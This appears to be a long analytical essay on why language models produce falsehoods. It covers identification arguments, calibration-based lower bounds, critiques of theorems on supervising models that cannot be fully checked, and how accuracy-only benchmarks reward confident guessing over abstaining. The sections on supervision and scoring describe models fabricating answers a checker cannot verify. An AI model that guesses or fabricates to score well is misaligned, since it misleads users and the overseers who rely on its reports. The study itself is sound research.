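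Since the corpora C(w₁) and C(w₂) are identical, A(C(w₁)) and A(C(w₂)) are the same model for any learning rule A. (If training involves random choices, each possible model has the same probability in both worlds.) Any claim this model outputs about Town 417 is therefore the same in both worlds and false in one of them. The model can avoid falsehood in both only by abstaining, and then nobody learns anything about the town from it. The argument holds for any model size, loss function or amount of computation, and it applies equally to a person who knows only this corpus.

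Statisticians call this a failure of identification. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, define two structures as observationally equivalent if they give the same distribution of observations. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent structures. The encyclopedia entry *Statistical Identifiability* gives the example of measurements whose average is the difference between two unknown numbers. More measurements give a better estimate of the difference, but they never determine either number, since 7 − 4 and 103 − 100 are both 3. Finding the numbers takes outside information or a different way of observing. In the toy corpus, the text identifies the source's verdict on each town, but that verdict depends on both the town and the source's reliability, and the text does not separate the two.

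The copying model's tracking score T is 0.6 in the first world but −0.6 in the reversed one, where the model is more likely to describe a town as being on a river if the town is not on one.

So the model in the first world does track truth to some degree, and the argument does not contradict this. Sensitivity depends only on the closest worlds in which Town 417 is dry, where the source is as reliable as before. The reversed world, with 1,000 changed towns and a changed source, is much further away. The argument shows that a learner cannot tell from this text alone whether its answers track the truth or run against it.

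### The lowest error any rule can reach

Real corpora from two different worlds would rarely match exactly. A result named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam gives the best any learner can do at telling them apart when they match only partly.

Let P(x) be the probability that people write the corpus x in the first world, and Q(x) the probability that they write it in the second. Suppose that the two worlds are equally likely. A rule for guessing the world amounts to choosing a set A of corpora after which it guesses "second". It errs with probability P(A) in the first world and 1 − Q(A) in the second, so its average error is

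½[P(A) + 1 − Q(A)] = ½[1 − (Q(A) − P(A))].

The difference Q(A) − P(A) can't exceed the total variation distance between P and Q, written TV, so the average error is at least (1 − TV)/2. A rule that guesses "second" for exactly those corpora that are more probable in the second world achieves this minimum, so (1 − TV)/2 is the best possible average error (Balakrishnan and Tong, 2020, *Advanced Statistical Theory I*). *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives the same expression as a lower bound on a rule's error in the world where it does worse.

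When the corpora are identical, the total variation distance (TV) is 0 and the best rule is wrong half the time. Suppose instead that a surveyor in the first world has a 10% chance of adding a distinctive sentence to the corpus, and that this sentence never appears in the second world. TV is then 0.1. The best rule guesses "first" if the sentence is there and "second" otherwise, and its average error is 45%.

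A small difference is much easier to detect when it recurs across many documents. The squared Hellinger distance never exceeds TV, and Balakrishnan and Tong give its value for n independent documents as 1 − (1 − h²)ⁿ, where h² is the distance for one document. With h² = 0.001 and 10,000 documents, the distance is above 0.9999, so the best rule errs less than once in 20,000 cases. If h² = 0, the distance stays at zero for any number of documents.

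The impossibility therefore holds only if the text in the two worlds matches exactly, or differs so little that even a corpus the size of the web does not reveal the difference. The formula overstates what real learners can do. Web pages contain text copied from one another, so a million of them may carry much less information than a million independent documents. The best rule also relies on advance knowledge of what people would write in each world, which no language model starts with.

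### What a prior contributes

The coin toss also depends on the two worlds being equally likely. If the first has a prior probability of 0.95, a rule that always guesses it will be wrong only 5% of the time, even though the text is identical in both. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* gives the general formula. With prior probabilities π and 1 − π, the lowest average error is

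½[1 − Σ |πP(x) − (1 − π)Q(x)|],

where the sum runs over all possible corpora. If P and Q are the same, this reduces to the smaller of π and 1 − π, here 0.05.

None of that improvement comes from the text. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first world after reading a corpus x is 0.95P(x) / [0.95P(x) + 0.05P(x)], which is still 0.95. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) notes that one needs no observations if one can tolerate an error as large as the smaller prior. It also quotes a standard textbook remark that the effect of the prior disappears in large samples. That holds when the two distributions differ, because the evidence eventually outweighs any prior short of certainty. Here the distributions are the same, so the prior keeps its full effect however large the corpus is.

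The 5% is also an average over both worlds. In the reversed world, the rule that always guesses the first world is wrong every time, and reading more text would not correct it. Only information from outside the corpus, such as a survey of a few towns or general knowledge of how reliable people are, can settle whether 0.95 is a reasonable prior.

Statisticians are used to relying on priors in this way. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that a prior can sometimes make a quantity identifiable in the Bayesian sense when the data alone cannot. In *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012), the values that fit the data equally well form a set. The data carry no information about which value in the set is correct, and a prior over the set is a way to bring in the researchers' beliefs.

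For a language model, the inductive bias of the learning rule acts as the prior. A rule that favoured worlds in which most statements are true would pick the first world over the reversed one. Next-token training has no term for truth, so any such preference would have to arise indirectly, for example because true statements fit together more simply than false ones. Early evidence suggests that this helps only when the errors don't follow a consistent rule. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found that small models did not favour correct mathematics over a false rule that was equally frequent and consistent. When the errors were random, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, assigned 59% of the probability to correct answers.

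### Every fact reversed, or only one

The reversed world makes the proof simple, but it is easy to rule out. If the only candidates are the first world and its reverse, one visit to Town 417 also settles the facts about the other 999 towns. Knowing that the source is right more than half the time, or that most towns lie on rivers, would also be enough. Several independent sources can narrow the possibilities further.

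A reversed version of the whole web is also hard to imagine, because people act on what they write, and the results affect what they write next. Engineers who were wrong about most properties of steel would build bridges that fell down, and people would report the collapses. For the text to stay the same, those reports would have to be missing or wrong too, along with everything written in response to them. Logic also rules out a complete reversal. If Town 1 lies on a river and Town 2 does not, then "at least one of the two lies on a river" is true, and it stays true if Town 2 is the one on a river instead.

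A single error that every source repeats is much more realistic. Suppose everyone writes that Town 417 lies on a river. In one world this is true. In the other, the town is dry and everyone has copied the mistake from the same old map, but everything else is the same. The mistake lowers the accuracy of the toy corpus's single source only from 80% to 79.9%, so knowing how reliable the source is in general would not reveal it. Visiting other towns would not reveal it either, because those visits only help to estimate that general reliability, which is the basis for the 94% probability that an honest predictor gives to a "river" verdict.

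A learner that knew the source was right about exactly 800 towns could rule out the fully reversed world, but it still couldn't tell which 200 verdicts were wrong. There are more than 10²¹⁵ ways to choose those 200, and each gives a world that fits the same text.

Contamination is the case between these two, where some share of the text is false and the learner doesn't know which part. Lecture slides from Stanford University show how the two-world argument works for numerical measurements. A share 1 − ε of the readings scatter around the true value, and the remaining share ε can be anything. Two slightly different true values, each with its own contamination, can then produce the same distribution of readings. The best achievable squared error for n readings is then at least of the order of 1/n + ε², and more readings shrink only the first term.

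Yes-or-no facts are harder to corrupt. Suppose people who have visited Town 417 and report correctly write a share 1 − ε of the sentences about whether it lies on a river, and a forger writes the rest. At least 1 − ε of the sentences place the town on a river if it is on one, and at most ε do if it isn't. The two cases can produce the same text only if ε is at least one half. A learner that knows the forger writes less than half of the sentences can go by the majority, given enough sentences.

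The version of the argument that covers every fact at once relies on a world that a little outside knowledge rules out. The version about shared errors is hard to rebut, but it applies only to claims about which the sources would have written the same thing whether the claims were true or false.

### A fixed policy in two worlds

Mason and Anand's first theorem resembles the argument from identical text but starts from the finished model. They consider a question that has an answer in world A and none in world B. In their Dr. Yamamoto example, the study exists only in world A, so honesty in their sense requires stating its conclusion there and abstaining in world B.

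The theorem states that no policy that receives only the question can be honest in both worlds with a margin ε below 0.5. The proof has four steps:

1. The policy π depends only on q, so its response probabilities are the same in both worlds.
2. Honesty in world A requires a probability of at least 1 − ε for the correct answer.
3. Honesty in world B requires a probability of at least 1 − ε for abstention.
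4. The correct answer and abstention are different responses, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But the two requirements add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5.

With ε = 0.05, for instance, the policy would need a total probability of 1.9. The proof is valid, and Mason and Anand have also checked it in the computer proof language Lean.

As an argument about training, it is weak in its first step, which puts the same trained model in both worlds. If Dr. Yamamoto had published the study, other researchers might have cited it, and databases would have listed it. The corpora would then differ, and training would produce different models in worlds A and B. The model in world A would need a 95% probability for the conclusion, and the model in world B would need a 95% probability for abstention. Because these probabilities come from two different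 models, they can add up to more than 1.

The same proof applies to a printed encyclopaedia. A given copy has the same entry on Dr. Yamamoto whichever world it is in, so it can't be right in both. But encyclopaedias can still be informative, because editors in the two worlds would have printed different entries.

The theorem does apply to training when the corpus contains no trace of the study, perhaps because it came out too late or in a journal that nobody collected. The two worlds then produce the same corpus and the same trained model. But the conclusion already follows from the argument about identical text, and the theorem adds only that the definition of honesty requires different responses from the same model in the two worlds.

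Mason and Anand's proof does not support their further claim that the result holds for a system that looks things up internally, as long as it outputs only text. A system that searches a library catalogue could print the study's conclusion in world A and "I found no such study" in world B. Both outputs are ordinary text, but the system's response no longer depends only on the question. When they discuss systems that retrieve documents, Mason and Anand accept that such systems can in theory behave differently in the two worlds.

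### Training under a supervisor who cannot check everything

Their second theorem concerns whether training could teach such a system to behave honestly. The system now receives documents d along with the question, and a supervisor rewards its responses. The supervisor has a budget B for checking each response. If the check fits within B, the supervisor sees its result. Otherwise the supervisor sees only the question and the response.

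The theorem concerns a plausible response about Dr. Yamamoto's study that may be correct in world A but is a fabrication in world B, and that costs too much to check in either. Mason and Anand argue as follows:

1. Each training update depends on what the supervisor observes and on the reward that follows.
2. The supervisor can't check the response in either world, so the observations are the same.
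3. The rewards are therefore the same.
4. The expected updates to the model's parameters are therefore the same.
5. Honesty requires giving the response in world A and abstaining in world B.
6. Training that makes the same updates in both cases can't teach the system to treat them differently.

They defend the limited budget by arguing that long answers take a lot of work to check. The claims in a response have to agree with one another, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 among 10 claims to 190 among 20. They assert, without measuring it, that ordinary text has enough of these connections for the work of checking to grow faster than the number of claims. If so, a supervisor with a fixed budget could not fully check answers beyond some length.

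The problem starts at step 4. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update is the reward multiplied by the gradient of ln π(r|q, d), the direction in parameter space that makes response r more probable given question q and documents d. If the documents differ between the worlds, the gradient will generally differ too, even when the reward is the same. The Lean version of the theorem assumes that the updates depend only on the supervisor's observations, then proves that the updates are equal across the worlds. Mason and Anand say that the rest follows informally.

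But step 6 would not follow even if the updates were equal, because a single set of parameters can produce different responses to different documents. For example, suppose a program copies the study's conclusion when the documents contain it and abstains otherwise. It behaves differently in the two worlds without any change to its code.

The proof also considers only the question that the supervisor can't check. Suppose the supervisor can easily check 900 questions out of 1,000. On those, rewards could teach the system to answer when its documents contain the answer and to abstain when they don't. The same parameters produce its responses to the other 100, so what it learned can carry over. The proof doesn't show that this is impossible, which the theorem requires.

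There is some evidence that a signal learned from labeled text can work on kinds of text that nobody labeled. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* trained linear classifiers on a model's internal states to predict where a much larger model would be more confident. Higher confidence in the larger model indicates that the smaller one lacks knowledge, rather than that the text is hard for anyone to predict. Classifiers trained on one kind of text also worked on others, though they predicted confidence about the next token rather than the truth of claims.

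Honesty where the supervisor can check still doesn't guarantee honesty elsewhere. One system might answer only when its documents support the answer, while another might do this only where the supervisor can check and make things up elsewhere. Both earn the same reward on the 900 questions, so only the learning rule's inductive bias can favour one over the other. The identification problem therefore applies to rules of behaviour as well as to worlds.

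Mason and Anand restrict the theorem's scope. They say the limited supervisor represents people checking a finished system's answers under limits on time and cost. Those who label training data can spend as long as they like on each example, and the paper excludes retraining for honesty. These restrictions are hard to reconcile with a theorem about what a learning algorithm can converge to, or with the abstract's claim that the results hold regardless of training procedure. In any case, the second theorem does not apply to distribution matching on its own, which involves neither a supervisor nor a reward.

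### Judges who check other judges

Mason and Anand prove that if one supervisor can't tell a fabrication from a fact, it doesn't help to add more supervisors in a chain where each sees only what the previous one passed on. What the second supervisor receives is a function of what the first received. If the first receives the same thing in both worlds, so does the second, and by induction so does every later supervisor.

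The lemma is a special case of the standard data-processing inequality, which *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* also covers. Processing an observation, even with random steps, can't lower the best achievable error. If two equally likely worlds produce identical text, a chain of 100 judges who receive that text will still be wrong half the time.

The result depends on the judges having no information of their own. A second judge who works in the field may know that Dr. Yamamoto doesn't exist, and one with access to a library can look for the study. Mason and Anand exclude arrangements in which a later judge goes back to the original response, or in which the system passes on its retrieval records. This leaves a fairly narrow class of pipelines, which a careful organisation would have little reason to build.

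### Testing four models

Mason and Anand also tested whether anything in a model's output or internal calculations indicates fabrication. They used OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. All four had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, so the results do not isolate the effect of matching text.

Each model answered 200 questions, for a total of 800 responses. Half of the questions had known answers, including 20 about strange but true facts, such as the cube-shaped droppings of wombats. The other half had no right answer to give, because they asked about invented people, papers and historical events, fabricated citations, and things that are private or in the future.

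The main result is that the models tended to express more confidence when they were wrong than when they were right. The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A signal no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The models' self-reported confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36.

This is a poor result for anyone who trusts the stated confidence, but the confidence is still informative. A supervisor who reversed the ranking would get an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72, and the top of that range is above the 0.70 ceiling that Mason and Anand give for signals taken from text. The finding is hard to assess because they quote the question they asked the models but give almost no detail about how they collected and scored the replies. If some models expressed high confidence that they were right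 to decline, as Şenol and colleagues observed in other models, that could account for part of the reversal.

The signal that Mason and Anand recommend is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is low when one token gets nearly all the probability. Averaged over a response, it had an AUC of 0.757 across the four models. They then simulated a supervisor who can check only some of the responses, and compared ways of choosing which ones:

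| Method of choosing responses to check | Accuracy with 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.8% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Random choice (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| Length of response | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Mason and Anand did not report results for checking responses at random, so the figures in that row follow from the 24.2% of responses that were initially wrong, assuming that a check repairs any error it finds. Against this baseline, entropy adds 7.1 percentage points when the supervisor checks 30% of responses. But length alone adds 4.5 points, so even the plain text helps a supervisor find errors. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only fabrications that look the same to the supervisor as true answers, and many fabrications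 in practice look different.

The AUC for entropy also measures how well entropy separates questions with known answers from questions without, whatever the models answered, according to the paper's appendix. About 606 of the 800 responses were acceptable before any checking. Even if all 400 responses to answerable questions were correct, at least about 206 of the 400 responses to unanswerable ones must have been acceptable too. A signal can therefore separate the two kinds of question well without separating honest responses from fabricated ones.

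Another weakness is that the researchers used Qwen3, one of the four models under test, to judge whether responses were correct when simple matching could not settle it. One of the two researchers then reviewed 80 responses without seeing Qwen3's labels and agreed with 75 of them. That is reassuring about the labels' overall accuracy, but an outside reviewer would have been better.

Tests on five further models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, gave AUCs between 0.65 and 0.88. The researchers had only the five most probable tokens at each step, so they could only approximate the entropy. The rankings of questions by entropy were also less similar across these models, with an average rank correlation of 0.36 compared with 0.762 among the original four. The signal appears to extend beyond small models, though its strength varies a lot.

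### Does fabrication go with low or high entropy?

Mason and Anand's paper contains conflicting answers to this question. They write in the background section that models often fabricate with low entropy, while less common knowledge produces higher entropy. In one figure caption, fabricated responses also have the lower entropy. But in another figure, a known fact has low entropy, a plausible fabrication has high entropy and an absurd one has very high entropy.

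Their discussion of citations fits only the second pattern. They report that models produce invented citations with low entropy and real ones with higher entropy. They call this an inversion of the usual signal, which implies that fabrications usually have high entropy. They also warn that a trained refusal such as "I don't know" has low entropy and so looks like a confident correct answer, which again assumes that correct answers have low entropy. The most consistent reading is that fabrications had high entropy in general but low entropy when they were citations. An AUC of 0.757 can't confirm this by itself, because it depends on whether the researchers treated high or low entropy as the sign of fabrication.

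The exception for citations makes sense because a model can make up a reference from a common surname, a recent year and a familiar form, all of which are easy to predict. To give a real one, it has to reproduce particular details that may appear only a few times in the corpus. Mason and Anand therefore recommend checking whether the cited work exists when a response includes a citation. Adding that check raised accuracy by 1.6 points when the supervisor checked 30% of responses, but lowered it by 0.6 points at 10%.

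They present entropy as a way out of their impossibility results, on the grounds that a model can't easily change it without becoming less correct. But "correct" in next-token training means matching the text. The copying model gives each of the source's verdicts a probability of 1, so its entropy on the verdict is zero for both the 800 true ones and the 200 false ones. As a test of truth on these towns, entropy would have an AUC of exactly 0.5. It also can't help distinguish the first world from the reversed one, because training produces the same model in both, with the same internal calculations. Entropy can reveal where the training text was thin or contradictory, which may be why it works on invented people and events, but it can't reveal a false claim that the text repeats consistently.

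## Why do models state falsehoods even when their training text contains none?

Models can state falsehoods even when their training text contains none, because no corpus mentions every fact. Suppose a corpus contains true sentences such as "The mayor of Town 12 was born on 3 May", but never mentions the birthday of Town 417's mayor. Training produces the same model whichever of the 365 dates is correct (ignoring leap years), so the model can avoid falsehood in every case only by abstaining, for example by saying "I don't know". But training it to match the distribution of the text pushes it towards guessing a date.

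Models trained on entirely true text state falsehoods because they learn from only a finite sample. By the earlier bound on falsehood rates, a model that matched such a text perfectly would never produce a falsehood. In what follows, p is therefore the distribution of the wider stream of writing from which the corpus is sampled, not the frequencies in the corpus itself. A model that matched the corpus exactly would only repeat its true sentences, but it would give zero probability to every true sentence the sample missed.

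### Calibration for a model that writes

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, extended calibration from stated probabilities to models that generate text. Their definition applies to factoids, which are arbitrary, plausible pieces of information that are either true or false, however they are worded. Let p(y) be the probability that a document from the wider stream contains factoid y, and q(y) the probability that a document generated by the model contains it. The model is calibrated if, for every value z, the factoids with q(y) = z have an average p(y) of z.

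Calibration is a weak requirement. A model is calibrated exactly when its distribution can be produced from p by sorting the factoids into groups, in any way, and sharing each group's total probability equally among its members. Kalai and Vempala call such a distribution a coarsening of p. For example, suppose three true factoids have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in the text, and a false one has 0%. A model that can't tell the 20% factoid from the false one can give each of them 10% and still be calibrated, although it now states a falsehood a tenth of the time. A model that generates all four equally often is calibrated too. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between q and the coarsening of p that groups together factoids to which the model gives similar probabilities.

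Kalai and Vempala define calibration over information because calibration over words has little to do with whether a model's statements are true. Older trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were naturally calibrated word by word. They rarely produced plausible falsehoods, but only because they mostly produced gibberish.

### Counting the facts that occur once

The next step is to estimate what fraction of the wider stream consists of facts missing from the corpus. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus divided by the number of documents.

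This works because removing a random document removes its fact from the corpus only if that fact appeared exactly once. The share of documents with a once-only fact is therefore the chance that a document states a fact the others don't, and adding one more document barely changes that chance. Suppose that in a corpus of ten documents, five state one fact, two state another, and the other three each state a fact found nowhere else. The estimate is 3/10, so about 30% of further documents should state a fact that the corpus lacks.

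Ten documents give only a rough estimate. With a million independent documents, the estimate has a 99% probability of being within 0.8 percentage points of the true value, whatever the distribution of facts. Kalai and Vempala call the estimate the monofact rate, and later work calls it the singleton rate.

### Why a calibrated model errs at that rate

Kalai and Vempala assume an idealised corpus in which every document is true, contains at most one factoid and is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. False factoids far outnumber true ones. The facts are also regular, meaning that, given the corpus, every factoid absent from it is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability of appearing in a new document. The corpus therefore doesn't help in guessing which of the absent factoids are true.

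With a singleton rate of 20%, the proof runs as follows:

1. About 20% of the wider stream states true factoids that are absent from the corpus.
2. A calibrated model must give absent factoids nearly the same total probability, 20%. Coarsening can shift some of this to factoids in the corpus, but very little, because the absent ones are so much more numerous.
3. Nearly all absent factoids are false, and the corpus gives no clue to which are true. Whichever ones the model favours, each has the same tiny chance of being true.
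4. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods.
5. A miscalibrated model can have a lower falsehood rate, but only by about the amount of its miscalibration.

Step 3 is the argument from identical text again. Calibration adds step 2, which rules out abstaining whenever the corpus lacks the answer. In full, with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of world and of n training documents,

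falsehood rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

The factor of 300 comes from turning a statement about averages into a 99% guarantee, and it limits where the theorem is useful. For invented citations, there are so many possible falsehoods that the term containing this factor is negligible. But a birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is at least 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and the theorem guarantees nothing at 99% confidence. It also guarantees nothing about whether towns lie on rivers, since there is only one false answer for each true one.

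No general lower bound on the falsehood rate that relies on calibration alone could be much higher than the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala describe a learning rule that spreads a probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over the factoids absent from the corpus, and the rest evenly over those in it. The result would be a terrible language model, but it is nearly calibrated with high probability, and its falsehood rate never exceeds the singleton rate.

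The theorem predicts different falsehood rates for different kinds of fact. One of Kalai and Vempala's examples is a post about who ate what for lunch, when, where and why. If half of such posts contain a fact that occurs only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Books and articles, by contrast, usually appear in several catalogues, CVs and reference lists, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. The theorem also doesn't explain errors about facts that follow learnable rules, such as 572 < 120,523.

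### Does a low loss require calibration?

The theorem applies to calibrated models, but training lowers the loss, which Kalai and Vempala acknowledge is different from making a model calibrated. They imagine changing a model so that it outputs only the word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves as before the other 1%. This change brings its falsehood rate below 1% and raises its loss by at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, per document. The increase is small for a 1,000-token document, whose entropy would be about 1,690 nats by Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of 1.69 nats per token. A fairly low loss therefore doesn't by itself make a model state falsehoods.

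Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, addressed this gap by considering what further training would do to such a model. Let A be the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Their measure of miscalibration is δ = |q(A) − p(A)|, the difference between how often the model generates strings in A and how often they occur in the text. Now multiply the model's probability for every string in A by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The loss becomes

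L(s) = L(1) − p(A) ln s + ln(s q(A) + 1 − q(A)).

At s = 1, the slope of this curve is q(A) − p(A), which has size δ. If δ is not zero, a slight change in s lowers the loss, so the model was not at a local minimum. For example, if the model gives A a probability of 90% and the text gives it 80%, the best s is 0.44, which lowers the loss by 0.044 nats. For the "yay" model, the same adjustment lowers the loss by up to the full 4.6 nats, so training would quickly undo the trick.

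The argument requires the model to be flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment, which seems likely for large networks. It also requires the loss to be averaged over the wider stream rather than over the corpus. A model that has memorised its corpus has minimised its training loss but is badly calibrated to new text. A single pass through the text comes close to meeting the second condition, because each batch is new to the model when the loss is computed, but many passes over the same text may not.

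The evidence from real models is limited. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report showing that the base model's probabilities on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy well. The match was worse after reinforcement learning. But choosing among four lettered options is quite different from generating facts, and Kalai and Vempala say their form of calibration may be infeasible to measure for many models.

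### From writing text to classifying it

Kalai and colleagues also gave a more general proof, which compares generating valid text with recognising it. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible errors. In the recognition task, half of the strings are valid ones drawn from p, and the other half are drawn evenly from E. Any language model can serve as a classifier by accepting a string as valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If m is the share of strings it misclassifies, then

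falsehood rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the calibration gap at that same threshold. The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately:

- Accepted errors: each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to the falsehood rate as they do to m.
- Rejected valid strings: let B be all the strings at or below the threshold. The rejected valid strings make up p(B)/2 of the test. The model gives B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this goes to valid strings, since each gets no more than 1/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

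If a birthday is missing from the corpus, its true date has no effect on the trained model, so we can imagine choosing the date at random after training ends. On average, the classifier is then wrong on half the questions about that birthday, whichever dates the model favours. A calibrated model's rate of falsehoods is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, so the model gives falsehoods nearly as much probability as the text gives to missing birthdays.

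The proof applies whether or not a model generates text one token at a time. Some researchers have blamed token-by-token generation for falsehoods, since a model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" may have no truthful way to finish. Kalai and Vempala reply that any distribution over whole documents can also be written as a series of next-token probabilities, so the two descriptions are statistically equivalent.

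### The bound in numbers

The 2025 paper applies this result to questions and answers. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and only one way to write it. The training text gives that answer with some fixed probability and otherwise says "I don't know", which counts as valid. Let N be the number of training examples, r the singleton rate, and K the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the text, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

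falsehood rate ≥ r − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With a million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per birthday, the deduction for wrong answers is 2/364, or 0.5 percentage points. The deduction for sample size is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or 11.8 points. This leaves a floor of 7.7% before subtracting δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated learning rule can keep the falsehood rate below r − r/(K + 1) + 13/√N, again with 99% probability. At other corpus sizes, with everything else unchanged, the two formulas give:

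| Training examples | Deduction for sample size | Floor before subtracting δ | Rate a calibrated rule can stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | none | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The floor rises with N because the guarantee becomes tighter, not because more data makes models worse. In practice, a larger corpus may have a lower singleton rate. The same constants appear in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026.

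Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The theorem is narrower, because its singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, not the share of distinct facts. If 200,000 birthdays appear once and 800,000 appear ten times each, a fifth of the birthdays are singletons, but they account for only 200,000 of 8.2 million examples, or 2.4%. The falsehood rate also weights each question by how often it comes up in the text, so a user who asks only about obscure mayors could see a far higher error rate than the average.

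A model at the floor can still track the truth about much of what it has read. The learning rule behind the upper limit memorises every answer in the corpus, so its tracking score T is 1 for the birthdays given there. For birthdays missing from the corpus, T is 0, because the model is equally likely to guess a date whether or not that date is correct.

A model that gives the memorised answers and says "I don't know" to everything else makes no errors and is honest in the ordinary sense. But if the wider stream always answers the missing questions, and they make up 20% of it, then δ is 0.2 and the floor disappears. Distribution matching penalises this model because people who write about a mayor's birthday usually know the date. Adding more "I don't know" sentences to the text would not be enough, as the *Nature* article also argues. They would have to appear after the questions that the model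 can't answer, and the writers couldn't have known which those would be.

### Poor models and false text

The reduction to classification also covers errors not caused by missing facts. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it can't correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", which end in the same two words. If both openings are equally common and the only options are "her mind" and "his mind", the model must be wrong at least half the time.

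A model can also have all the information it needs and still use it badly. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues point out that models receive this word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hides the individual letters.

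False training text is another source of error, and the theorems exclude it by assumption. Kalai and colleagues note in the 2025 paper, under "Garbage in, Garbage out", that base models may reproduce the factual errors in their corpora. They don't treat this formally because they consider the parallel with training a classifier on bad data obvious. They expect falsehood rates to be higher with noisy text than with clean text, but they don't prove it. In the simplest case, the two kinds of error add. Suppose the corpus covers 80% of birthday questions and gets a tenth of those wrong. A model that copies these answers and guesses the rest would have a falsehood rate of about 28%, with 8 points from copying and 20 from guessing.

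### Are these errors inevitable?

Some writers, including Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli in 2024, have argued that no language model can avoid hallucination. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a system that uses a database and a calculator to answer a fixed set of questions and well-formed sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* also says hallucination is avoidable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Vempala, in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, says that later training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

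The counterexample shows that not every system must err, but it avoids errors by answering very few questions. Errors are not quite inevitable even for base models. The theorem allows a miscalibrated base model to avoid these errors, and the local-minimum argument gives a reason to expect good calibration but does not guarantee it for every training run.

Kalai and Vempala also say that real text may allow a lower rate of false statements than their idealised corpus. Documents usually contain several facts, and many facts have at least a mild pattern. A sentence giving a mayor's star sign, for example, would narrow the possible birthdays from 365 to about 30. The birthday would then no longer be fully arbitrary, but a model guessing among 30 dates would still usually be wrong.

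Another option is to change the training objective. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Vempala suggests penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong next token, but warns that this might have other undesirable effects. This would not be pure distribution matching, because training would no longer push the model to say "I don't know" as often as people do.

### Why finished systems still guess

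Even if later training can teach a model to abstain, finished systems still make things up. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score them. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed in 2025 gave no credit for abstaining.

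The *Nature* article extends this part of the argument by proposing "open rubric" questions, which include the scoring rule. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0, a model that is right with probability c scores c − L(1 − c) points on average by answering. Answering is worthwhile only if c is greater than L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3.

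Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. Without a stated rubric, this reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the rubric stated, the method scored better than ordinary answers for every model at error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models' ordinary answers scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

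The result at a penalty of 0 is less convincing than the others because the researchers replaced abstention there with a step in which the model chose the better of its two answers. That step might have raised accuracy even without a stated rubric, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stating one. The researchers also used default settings and did not adjust for cost, so the experiment can't rank the four models. All four had been trained well beyond distribution matching, so their scores are evidence about the incentives to guess but don't test the bound for base models.

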